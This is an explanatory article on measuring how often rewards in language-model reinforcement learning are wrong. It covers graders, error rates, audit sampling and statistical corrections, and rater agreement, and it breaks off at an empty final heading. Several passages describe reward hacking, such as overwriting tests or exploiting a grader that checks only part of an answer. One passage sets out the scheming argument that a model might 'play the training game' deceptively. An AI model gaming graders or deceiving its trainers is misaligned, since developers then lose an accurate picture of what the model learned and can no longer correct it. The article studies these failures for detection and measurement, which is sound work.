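# Measuring how often reward signals in frontier reinforcement learning are wrong

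## What counts as a wrong reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it to favour the kinds of attempts that scored well. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a first stage in which the model learns to predict text. It strongly influences how the finished model behaves, for instance whether it repairs a broken program or only hides the error message. The scores come from people, programs and other models, all of which make mistakes. It is hard to measure how often, because developers lack an infallible score to compare against and would have trained on one if they had it.

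### From grades to behaviour

The model being trained is usually called the *policy*, because what matters here is which responses it produces and how often. A *rollout* (some papers say trajectory) is one attempt by the policy at one task, including everything it wrote and did. The *grader* is whatever turns a rollout into a reward. An *environment* is a training task together with its tools, data and grader.

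Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out the training loop in four steps. The policy produces a group of rollouts for the same task, and the grader scores each of them. The algorithm then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Finally an update to the model's weights makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative one less so. This is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. It remains in use at the largest scale: DeepSeek trained the specialist models behind its V4 series with it. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a close relative that subtracts the group average and skips the division.

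In a group of eight rollouts with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, if four succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1 and each failure about −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. A lone reward on a hard task therefore produces a larger advantage than any single reward on an easier one, even when the lone reward is a mistake. If all eight scores are the same, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

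The grade is also coarse. *A Brief Overview* (2026) explains that GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response and applies it to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. A response may run to thousands of tokens and mix good steps with bad ones, and a mistaken reward reinforces them all.

### Kinds of grader

At first, people graded chatbot responses by comparing pairs and picking the better one. People are slow, so developers train a *reward model* on those comparisons and use it to score the rollouts. When a task has a definite answer, a program can do the grading. An *answer checker* extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer, using text rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. A *test suite* runs the code that the policy wrote and checks the output. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable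 rewards, and they often call the grader a verifier, although its checks can be wrong.

Much of what people want from a model has no such check. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives medicine and science as examples and describes the common substitute, a *model judge*, which is a second language model that scores the response, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for work that includes drafting and transactions, describes using deterministic checks wherever possible and model judges for the rest, after calibrating the judges against the preferences of subject-matter experts.

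Large training runs mix these graders. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot used rule-based rewards on reasoning and agentic tasks, model judges with several alternative rubrics on general-purpose tasks, and another language model to check answers to visual puzzles. In some environments it added a judge's score to a verified reward. A single reward error rate for such a run would average over very different graders and change with the mix of tasks.

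### The intended reward

A reward is wrong when it differs from the *intended reward*, which is the reward the designers would give if they saw and understood the whole rollout. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical ground-truth verifier, which is often too expensive to run or technically out of reach. The designers also have to decide what they want to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a success if the designers care about answers and as an error if they care about valid reasoning. Two teams could therefore honestly report different error rates for the same rollouts and grades.

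Once the intent is fixed, and rewards are either 1 or 0, a grader can go wrong in two directions. A *false positive* is a rollout that earned reward and should not have. A *false negative* is a rollout that should have earned reward and got none. Each has a conditional rate:

false positive rate = share of undeserving rollouts that the grader rewards

false negative rate = share of deserving rollouts that the grader refuses

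Statisticians combine the two in Youden's index:

J = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate

J is the probability that a deserving rollout is rewarded (1 minus the false negative rate) minus the probability that an undeserving one is rewarded (the false positive rate). It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that rewards good and bad work equally often, and negative for one that rewards bad work more often. GRPO compares rollouts only with their own group, so a bonus that every rollout has the same chance of receiving cancels out, leaving only the difference J to learn from. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.) Some graders give partial credit. On counting tasks, for example, Moonshot based the reward on the distance from the true count. For such graders, one must either choose a threshold or measure how far the score is from the intended one.

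A grade can be wrong for two different reasons. The grader may misapply its own criterion. For example, if an answer must equal the reference answer of 1/2, a checker that compares text will wrongly reject 0.5. Or the grader may apply its criterion correctly, but the criterion doesn't capture what the designers wanted. Lean, a system for checking formal mathematics, is about as reliable as graders get, but it certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone translated the problem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof of the wrong theorem still earns the reward.

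For rubrics, the difference matters in practice because a better judge can fix errors in applying the rubric but not flaws in the rubric itself. Gupta and Joshi cite a medical training run in which a strong judge did not become more likely to credit criteria wrongly, yet judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. A re-check using the same rubric would have missed this problem. Wrong answer keys arguably belong with bad rubrics, since a checker can match a wrong key faithfully. The distinction is less clear for test suites. A program that passes every test but fails on an input the tests omit is a false positive, whether one blames the suite for misjudging correctness or the designers for letting "passes these tests" stand in for it.

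The training record alone cannot show which rewards were wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that when the grader is the only source of information about correctness, the prompts, responses and grades from a run look statistically the same whether every accepted response was correct or some were not. More logging does not help. Finding the wrong rewards requires an *audit*, a second and more trusted check of rewards already given.

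### Four numbers called "the error rate"

Suppose an answer checker refuses 10% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, so that J = 0.88. It grades two batches of 1,000 rollouts. In the first the tasks are easy for the policy and 600 answers are correct. In the second they are hard and only 20 are. On average the checker produces these counts:

| | Easy batch (600 correct) | Hard batch (20 correct) |
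|---|---|---|
| Correct and rewarded | 540 | 18 |
| Correct and refused | 60 | 2 |
| Wrong and rewarded | 8 | 19.6 |
| Wrong and refused | 392 | 960.4 |
| Wrong grades, out of all grades | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Wrong rewards, out of all rewards paid | 1.5% | 52% |

The checker has not changed between the batches, and by the most familiar measure it does better on the second, with 97.8% of its grades right against 93.2%. Yet more than half of the rewards it pays there go to wrong answers. The reason is the one that makes a positive test for a rare disease less alarming than it sounds: when almost everything is wrong, a small fraction of the wrong answers can outnumber nearly all of the right ones. In general, if c is the share of rollouts that deserve reward,

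errors per graded rollout = c × FN rate + (1 − c) × FP rate

wrong share of paid rewards = (1 − c) × FP rate / [(1 − c) × FP rate + c × (1 − FN rate)]

More than half of the rewards this checker gives go to wrong answers once fewer than about 22 answers in 1,000 are correct, yet J stays at 0.88 however few are correct. J also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. A checker with the two rates swapped, refusing 2% of correct answers and accepting 10% of wrong ones, has the same J, but about 83% of its rewards on the hard batch would go to wrong answers. The example favors the checker by holding the error rates fixed as tasks get harder. Rad and colleagues expect the coverage and fidelity of tests to deteriorate on more difficult programming problems.

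*Errors per graded rollout* and the *wrong share of granted rewards* are thus separate quantities, though people report both as the error rate. Moya and colleagues call the second the hacked share, and they assume a grader that never rejects correct work, which the definition does not require. The wrong share is the relevant number if the concern is what the policy is rewarded for doing. It should be tracked alongside the total of undeserved rewards, because the share can fall while undeserved rewards become more common. For example, a policy might at first earn reward on 10% of its rollouts, with half of those rewards undeserved, and later on 60%, with a fifth undeserved. The wrong share would fall from 50% to 20%, while undeserved rewards would rise from 5% of all rollouts to 12%.

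A third figure is the *share of tasks with a faulty grader*. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which an attacker, allowed repeated tries, found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. A false positive is possible on those tasks, but a policy may never write the patch that passes, so 28.5% is not the share of rewards that are wrong. Conversely, a few faulty tasks can produce many false positives. If the easy batch above consisted of 125 tasks with eight rollouts each, its eight false positives might all come from one task or from eight different ones, so the share of tasks visibly affected could be 0.8% or 6.4%.

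The last of the four is the *share of rollouts that hack*. *Reward hacking* means earning reward through a grader's mistake instead of by doing the intended task. Researchers typically look for recognisable behaviour, such as overwriting the tests or listing the expected labels where the task was to find a rule. Gupta and Joshi report exploit rates from 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models on one set of graders for tool-using agents, so the figure depends on the policy as much as on the grader. How it relates to the false positive count depends on what a study counts as a hack. An arithmetic mistake that a loose checker accepts is a false positive, but few people would call it a hack. A failed attempt to overwrite the tests may be counted as a hack even though it earns no reward. Moya and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any incorrect response that the grader accepts, so their hack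 rate is not comparable with one from a study of test tampering.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two graders can match on every one of these numbers and still err in different ways. Egashira and colleagues define an error as *random* if, once the intended reward is known, it does not depend on the task or the response. The standard model flips each grade with a fixed probability. Real graders show something similar. The *Thomson* report notes that a model judge can score the same response differently from one run to the next, so part of the spread of rewards within a group is noise. Even this noise may not meet the strict definition, since a judge's scores probably vary more for borderline responses than for hopeless ones.

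A *systematic error* depends on a feature of the task or the response, so it recurs whenever that feature does. A checker that rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2 will reject it every time. Because the policy can learn to produce or avoid such features, error rates change during training even if the grader stays the same. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false negative rate started close to 100% and then fell quickly because one policy began answering in Chinese.

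Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a grader that rewards any response containing a certain word is easy to exploit. Their survey also describes a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. This error is perfectly repeatable but seems hard to exploit, because a policy that can get within one of a five-digit answer can probably get the exact answer. Exploitability therefore depends on both the grader and the policy. A weak policy that never produces the trigger gains nothing from the error, but a stronger one may find it within a few hundred updates, so an error rate measured before training can be misleading.

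Wrong rewards also matter to the debate on *scheming*, the hypothesis that a model might perform well in training as a means of gaining power later. AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) argues that human evaluators make systematic errors, so that in some situations a deceitful response earns more reward than an honest one. A model that "plays the training game", following the grade when it conflicts with the designers' intent, would then collect more reward than a model that does what they meant. In Cotra's simplest case, an evaluator with a false belief penalises the true answer and rewards the false one, so the same mistake produces both a false negative and a false positive. On this argument, honesty can at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if training contains no situation in which the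 model could realise that deceit would earn more. Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines a max-reward goal as one that, when pursued on the training data, earns roughly as much reward as the model's other abilities allow. Doing the task as intended is such a goal only to the extent that the grades follow the intent. What a model could gain by aiming at the grade therefore depends on how often the grades are wrong in ways it can predict, and it can't exploit random errors, however common they are.

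## Estimating an error rate from a re-checked sample

Re-checking rewards takes a lot of work, because the second check has to be more trustworthy than the first and usually takes longer. The result of Moya and colleagues mentioned earlier, which has a short proof, shows that looking for warning signs in the training run cannot in general replace re-checking, even though the run produces more data than anyone could read.

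### Why the training record is not enough

The proof assumes that the grader gives rewards of 1 or 0, never changes during training and accepts every correct response. The record contains every prompt, response and grade, along with the policy's weights, its gradients and anything computable from them. The training procedure and the monitor reading the record have no other source of information about correctness.

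Suppose there are two possible worlds, one in which every response the grader accepts is correct and one in which some accepted responses are wrong. The grader, prompts, starting weights and random choices are the same in both. At the first training step, both runs draw the same prompt and sample the same response. The grader gives it the same reward in both worlds, because the reward depends only on the prompt and the response. The updates are therefore identical, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The two runs produce identical records, so a monitor that reads only these records must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither. If the monitor uses randomness, its chance of detecting the errors in the second world equals its chance of a false alarm in the first.

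Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong is not enough to identify which ones. If the accepted responses are divided in any way into correct and incorrect, and the two groups are then swapped, both versions fit the record equally well. A guess about any particular response is right in only one of them.

Moya and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds without the assumption that the grader accepts all correct work, because dropping it only adds possible worlds and the original indistinguishable pair is still among them. The assumption about outside knowledge matters more. A monitor has such knowledge if its designers have told it that overwriting the tests is cheating, and it may well catch a policy that does so. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds whatever "correct" turns out to mean. A monitor can therefore be useful, but only to the extent that someone has given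 it facts about the task.

A small experiment by the same team shows how misleading the reward can be. They trained a language model to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct.

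### Drawing two samples

An auditor first decides which rewards the estimate should describe, such as all the rewards for coding tasks between two checkpoints of a run. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates for graders come from a fixed set of outputs, although the policy's outputs shift as it learns. They recommend measuring both error rates, with intervals, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

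*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest handles a closely related problem, estimating every day what fraction of views went to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest counts views rather than posts because one post may have a million viewers and another none. Similarly, an auditor of rewards could count each reward once, which is the obvious option, or weight each reward by its advantage. Weighting is reasonable if the auditor is interested in the effect on the policy, because a group's only reward has a larger advantage than it would if the group had four.

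Rewarded and refused rollouts need separate samples, because they are used to estimate different error rates and one group may be much larger than the other. In the hard batch of the previous section, the checker rewarded about 38 rollouts in 1,000. A random sample of 100 from the whole batch would contain about four rewarded rollouts, too few to show that half of the rewards were undeserved.

Suppose a run has 100,000 rollouts, of which the grader rewarded 30,000, and an auditor re-checks 400 from each side:

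| | Rewarded | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts in the run | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Rollouts in the audit sample | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong grades in the sample | 32 (8%) | 12 (3%) |
| Estimated wrong grades in the run | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| 95% interval | 1,600 to 3,200 | 900 to 3,300 |

The interval for each side comes from the standard formula

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / sample size)

multiplied by the number of rollouts on that side. Each rewarded rollout in the sample stands for 75 in the run, and each refused one for 175. Adding up the sample without these weights would give 44 wrong grades out of 800, or 5.5%. With them, the estimate is 4,500 out of 100,000, or 4.5%.

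The share of rewards given in error, 8%, can be calculated from the left column alone, but the false positive and false negative rates require both columns. The estimated false positive rate is 3.4% (2,400 of the 70,300 rollouts that deserved no reward), and the estimated false negative rate is 7.1% (2,100 of the 29,700 that deserved one). Checking only rewarded work, as an auditor worried about reward hacking might, gives no information about how much good work the grader failed to reward.

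### Looking where the errors seem to be

If wrong rewards are rare, auditors who check rollouts at random will spend most of their time confirming correct ones. If they have a monitor that flags suspicious rollouts, it makes sense to check those more often, but it would be a mistake to then estimate the error rate as if the sample were random.

Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 of the 30,000 rewarded rollouts. An auditor re-checks 200 flagged and 200 unflagged rollouts, and finds that 100 of the flagged ones and 4 of the unflagged ones were wrongly rewarded. The raw error rate in the sample is 26%. But each flagged rollout in the sample represents 5 in the run, and each unflagged one represents 145, so the estimated number of wrong rewards is 100 × 5 + 4 × 145 = 1,080, or 3.6% of the total. More than half of these estimated errors are in unflagged rollouts, and an audit of only flagged rollouts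 would have missed them however the results were weighted.

Pinterest's system applies the same idea with a continuous score. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. The system then divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by that item's chance of selection, so a poor risk score widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. Moya and colleagues use the same weighting in their proposal to correct training with audits, and warn that small selection probabilities produce large weights and noisy estimates.

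Oversampling the rollouts that a monitor flags does not always give a more precise estimate, either. In the example, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.7% to 5.5%, and almost all of that width comes from the four errors among the unflagged rollouts. A plain random sample of 400 rewards would have given about as narrow an interval. Oversampling helps when the monitor's flags cover most of the errors, which is hard to know before the audit. Dobi and colleagues therefore try both schemes for a few days on each new policy and compare the number of violations found and the width of the interval.

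One well-designed sample can provide separate rates for different groups. Pinterest stores the country, part of the site and content age with each sampled item, then calculates a rate for each group from the same labels. For rewards, the equivalent groupings would be task type, training step and grader, although the intervals widen as the groups get smaller.

### When the audit finds no errors

If 300 randomly chosen rewards all turn out to be deserved, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the auditor had proved the grader perfect. A better question is how high the error rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of such a clean result. If a fraction p of rewards are wrong, the probability of drawing n good ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

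upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean re-checks, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of rewards are wrong. In a run that pays a million rewards, this still leaves room for almost 10,000 wrong ones, and an error with a narrow trigger can easily escape the sample altogether. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean re-checks.

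The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every wrong reward in the sample. If the auditor notices only 70% of them, the bound rises to 3 / (0.7 × n), or about 1.4% for the same 300 rewards.

### When the auditor makes mistakes too

Most audits have this problem, since the second check is itself a person, a longer test suite or a stronger model. Two numbers describe its reliability. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong rewards that the auditor flags, and *specificity* is the share of deserved rewards that it leaves unflagged. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for model judges, the flagged rate then mixes real errors with false alarms:

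flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives a correction that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is the auditor's Youden's index. Suppose the auditor flags 5% of rewards, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%. The estimated error rate is 0.03 / 0.68, or 4.4%. Out of 1,000 rewards, about 44 would be wrong, and the auditor would flag 31 of those along with 19 correct rewards. The 13 errors it misses nearly cancel the 19 false alarms, so the corrected rate is close to the raw 5%.

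If the specificity is 95% instead, which means three more false alarms per 100 good rewards, the estimate falls from 44 errors to zero. An auditor with that specificity would produce a 5% flagged rate even if the grader never rewarded bad work. If the specificity is lower still, the formula gives a negative number.

Few audits measure their specificity that precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs taken from reviews of scientific papers are similar. Its classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in a labelled set, for a specificity of 96.8%, and the paper sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever fewer than 3.2% of pairs are flagged. But 3 mistakes out of 94 are compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The paper sensibly accounts for this uncertainty in its interval by drawing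 new values of sensitivity and specificity each time it recalculates the estimate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the terms used here, and leaving out their small-sample adjustments,

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/g + T² × Se(1 − Se)/b] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where F is the flagged rate among n audited rewards, T is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from b known bad rewards and g known good ones. Take the first example again, with 2,000 audited rewards, 200 known good ones and 100 known bad ones. The interval around 4.4% runs from 1.3% to 7.5%, and about three quarters of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity. When errors are rare, then, expert time is often best spent on rewards that are probably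 fine, in order to find out how often the auditor objects to them. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten of each kind, and using it to decide how to split the rest.

A small calibration set can make an estimate too uncertain to be worth reporting. *Validating the Comparison, Not just the Scorer* (2026) compares two versions of an interactive evaluation. With 48 calibration labels for each version, the corrected difference could be anywhere between −0.146 and +0.197.

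Low sensitivity causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model judge that monitored customer transactions and detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If such a judge reported a 10% defect rate, the correction would put the true rate between 29% and 56%. The paper presents this range only as an order of magnitude because it measured sensitivity on defect patterns rather than individual conversation turns. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, and no correction can recover a true rate from zero flags.

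Researchers also disagree about whether an auditor needs recalibrating for every use. Lee and colleagues show that sensitivity and specificity carry over from one set of responses to another if the auditor's mistakes depend only on whether the response is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition on biology questions and found it failed badly. The same auditor had a Youden's index of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using one calibration for two models could even produce a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

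Both results are right under their own assumptions, but Fiedler's is more relevant to reward audits. A policy late in training can differ from its earlier self in much the way two models differ, and training may have taught it a style that the auditor finds persuasive. Fiedler compared separate models, not checkpoints of one run, so the size of the effect in training is unknown. Pinterest takes its calibration labels from the same probability sample as the audit, and an auditor of rewards could do the same at each checkpoint with little extra effort.

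### Rollouts of the same task

The intervals so far all assume that the audited rollouts are independent. But GRPO rollouts come in groups that share a task, and systematic errors tend to recur within a group, so eight errors from one faulty task are much weaker evidence about the grader as a whole than eight errors from eight tasks.

Gupta and Joshi's survey of October 2026 reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors on eight rollouts of one task. The figure comes from Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, who sampled 24,998 groups of eight responses to mathematics problems from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On this measure, 0 means that an error on one rollout says nothing about the other seven, and 1 means that the grader always gets all eight right or all eight wrong. Xin's 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.56. Survey statisticians convert such a correlation into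 a *design effect*, the factor by which clustering shrinks a sample:

design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 7 × 0.53 ≈ 4.7

A group of eight then carries the information of about 1.7 independent rollouts, and 8,000 rollouts from 1,000 tasks carry that of about 1,700.

The estimate has weaknesses. Xin computed the errors from the verdicts of rule-based checkers against reference answers, without human labels, and acknowledges that some of the correlation may only reflect differences in problem difficulty. That possibility matters for theories of how noise affects training, but it matters less to an auditor, because clustering, whatever causes it, makes the sample less informative. The correlation also varied with the form of the answer, from about zero for answers with units to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots, so a different mix of problems would give a different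 design effect.

An audit should therefore cover many tasks. With 1,000 re-checks and Xin's correlation, one rollout from each of 1,000 tasks gives as much information as 1,000 independent observations, while eight from each of 125 tasks give as much as about 212. If neither audit found an error, the upper bounds on the error rate would be 0.3% and roughly 1.4%, respectively. An auditor who samples one reward per task must still weight it by the number of rewards that task produced, or tasks with one reward will count as much as tasks with eight.

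When the data have already been collected in clusters, the confidence interval has to account for the clustering. One common method is the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole tasks at random, with replacement, until it has as many tasks as the original sample, and then recalculates the error rate. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, shows how large the difference can be. Zhang trained a small coding model on tests with known gaps, then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that a separate, larger set of tests rejected. Under written rules, 47.57% of them were actually wrong. If the programs were independent, the interval would be about 45.7% to 49.4%. Resampling by task gave 36.4% to 60.5%, about as wide as the interval expected from 66 independent programs. This wider interval indicates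 how far the share might move with a different set of similar tasks, not uncertainty about that run, since Zhang checked every disputed program.

### Using a model for most of the labels

Expert re-checks are slow, so it is tempting to let a model label thousands of rollouts and use a few expert labels to remove its bias. The standard method, *prediction-powered inference*, does this by adding two averages:

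estimate = average model label on the large sample + average of (expert label − model label) on the small sample

The first term is precise but biased. The second estimates the bias from rollouts that both the expert and the model have labelled. Their sum is correct on average, however bad the model is. If the model is poor, the second term is noisy, so a refined version of the method puts more weight on the expert labels alone. The method needs expert labels from the same population as the audit, but Fiedler found that it performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was weak.

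How much expert work this saves depends on the correlation between the two sets of labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method based on random samples can make the expert labels go further than a factor of

1 / (1 − correlation²)

even with unlimited model labels. They then proved that the squared correlation is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model gets its task right (and at least half the time). The factor is therefore at most 2. A judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates cannot cut the need for true labels by more than half.

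The theorem covers any yes-or-no score, so it applies to whether a reward was deserved. Suppose 5% of rewards are wrong and a model judge labels 95% of rewards correctly. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are wrong rewards. If it catches every wrong reward but also flags an equal number of good ones, the factor is 1.9. If it misses half of the wrong rewards and flags as many good ones as it misses bad ones, the factor is about 1.3, so 1,000 expert labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,300 expert labels alone. A judge that approves every reward would also be right 95% of the time, but it would not reduce the number of expert labels needed.

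In practice, the savings were often below the limit. On a multiple-choice knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found savings factors below 2 except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no raised the factor somewhat, to slightly above 2 for one model that was a little weaker than its judge. Dividing the sample into strata rarely gained more than a factor of 2 over ordinary stratified sampling.

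The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 20. An audit can sometimes make judging easier by giving the judge things the original grader lacked, such as a reference solution, extra tests or time to run the code. The developer would still need expert labels to check that the judge errs that rarely, and the labeled sample has to include enough wrong rewards to measure how many the judge misses.

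## What rater agreement and expert re-grading show about human judgements

An audit needs a trusted check, and for open-ended work that check is usually a person's judgement. People also make the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Lambert's *Preference Data* points out that the response they choose may still be bad, because it only had to be better than the alternative. Most of these comparisons have no answer key, so researchers estimate the reliability of the judgements by having the same comparison judged more than once.

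### How an agreement study works

Researchers can check human judgements by having several people rate the same items independently, then comparing their answers with each other or with those of the researchers who wrote the instructions. They can also show a rater the same item twice and see whether the answer changes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were. Raters saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Other pairs contained two identical responses, to catch raters who weren't reading.

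The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can look high just because one label is common. Suppose two raters mark 100 responses as harmful or safe:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Rater A: safe | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 responses. But each of them calls 10% of the responses harmful, and two people who did that at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

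kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is a better guide than the raw agreement of 90%, because the raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 responses that at least one of them called harmful.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be just as large in practice. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of whether models produce content harmful to disabled people, pairs of annotators agreed on 382 of 525 responses, or 73%, but kappa averaged only 0.31. Raters agree more when the question is more concrete. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people judging whether a model had refused a harmful request agreed on 183 of 185 responses, with a kappa of 0.946.

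### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that two raters each pick the better response with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

Agreement of 73% then implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 75%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because a mistake by either rater usually makes them disagree. Raters who are right only 16% of the time would also agree 73% of the time, so we have to assume that people are right more often than not to choose between the equation's two solutions.

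The other assumptions matter more. All four of these groups of raters would agree on 73% of comparisons:

| Raters | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, independently | 16% |
| Always right on 46% of pairs, guessing on the rest | 27% |
| All misled in the same way on 10% of pairs, with independent mistakes on the rest | 27% |
| Of one mind on 46% of pairs, evenly split by taste on the rest | 0% |

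The formula describes only the first group. It underestimates errors in the second, because pairs vary in difficulty, and in the third, because raters who share a bias can agree and all be wrong. Such biases are common, and Lambert lists several, including preferences for longer responses, certain formatting and flattery. The formula overestimates errors in the fourth group, where people disagree because they like different things and nobody has made a mistake.

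Showing raters the same pair twice helps distinguish guessing from settled taste, because raters who are guessing will contradict themselves on about half of the hard pairs. But repetition doesn't reveal a shared bias, because the same feature can mislead the same person twice.

### The early figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's early work on training models to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers trained labelers on a shared set of comparisons, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and continued to monitor them. On summaries from one model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). In the data used to train the reward model, labelers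 agreed with each other 72% of the time. These rates exclude comparisons on which someone expressed indifference, which probably raises them.

Agreement between researchers also depended on what they were comparing. It was about 80% when they compared a model's summary with a human one, and about 65% when they compared two samples from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. Raters face the second kind of comparison as training goes on. Agreement reached about 95% when the researchers had discussed the comparisons, but one can't use that figure in the formula because their judgements were no longer independent.

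In the same project, taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. A majority vote would not have helped if all the disagreement had come from pairs on which people guess or split evenly, so at least some of it had another source. Independent mistakes would predict a rise to about 78%, but a model in which everyone, including the researchers, is misled on a tenth of the pairs predicts about 77%, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial shared bias.

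*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The formula would put the screened group at 84% accuracy and the unscreened group at 87%, which is a reason to be careful with the formula. OpenAI had screened for things like sensitivity to harmful content, and labelers who notice more potential problems may also have more to disagree about.

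*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons. Sampling error makes that uncertain by about 5 points either way, and the team suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because its reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The two groups were also different kinds of rater, so the accuracy implied for the crowdworkers depends on how accurate the researchers were. If both groups were equally accurate, each was right about 75% of the time, but if the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right only 63% of the time.

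Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with broken links. Agreement between crowdworkers would conceal this kind of mistake, since two people who don't click a link may well make the same choice.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an even earlier OpenAI paper, reports that researchers and labelers agreed 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. These raters were choosing the best of several samples, so chance agreement was much lower than with two options, and the formula for two options does not apply.

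### Recent studies

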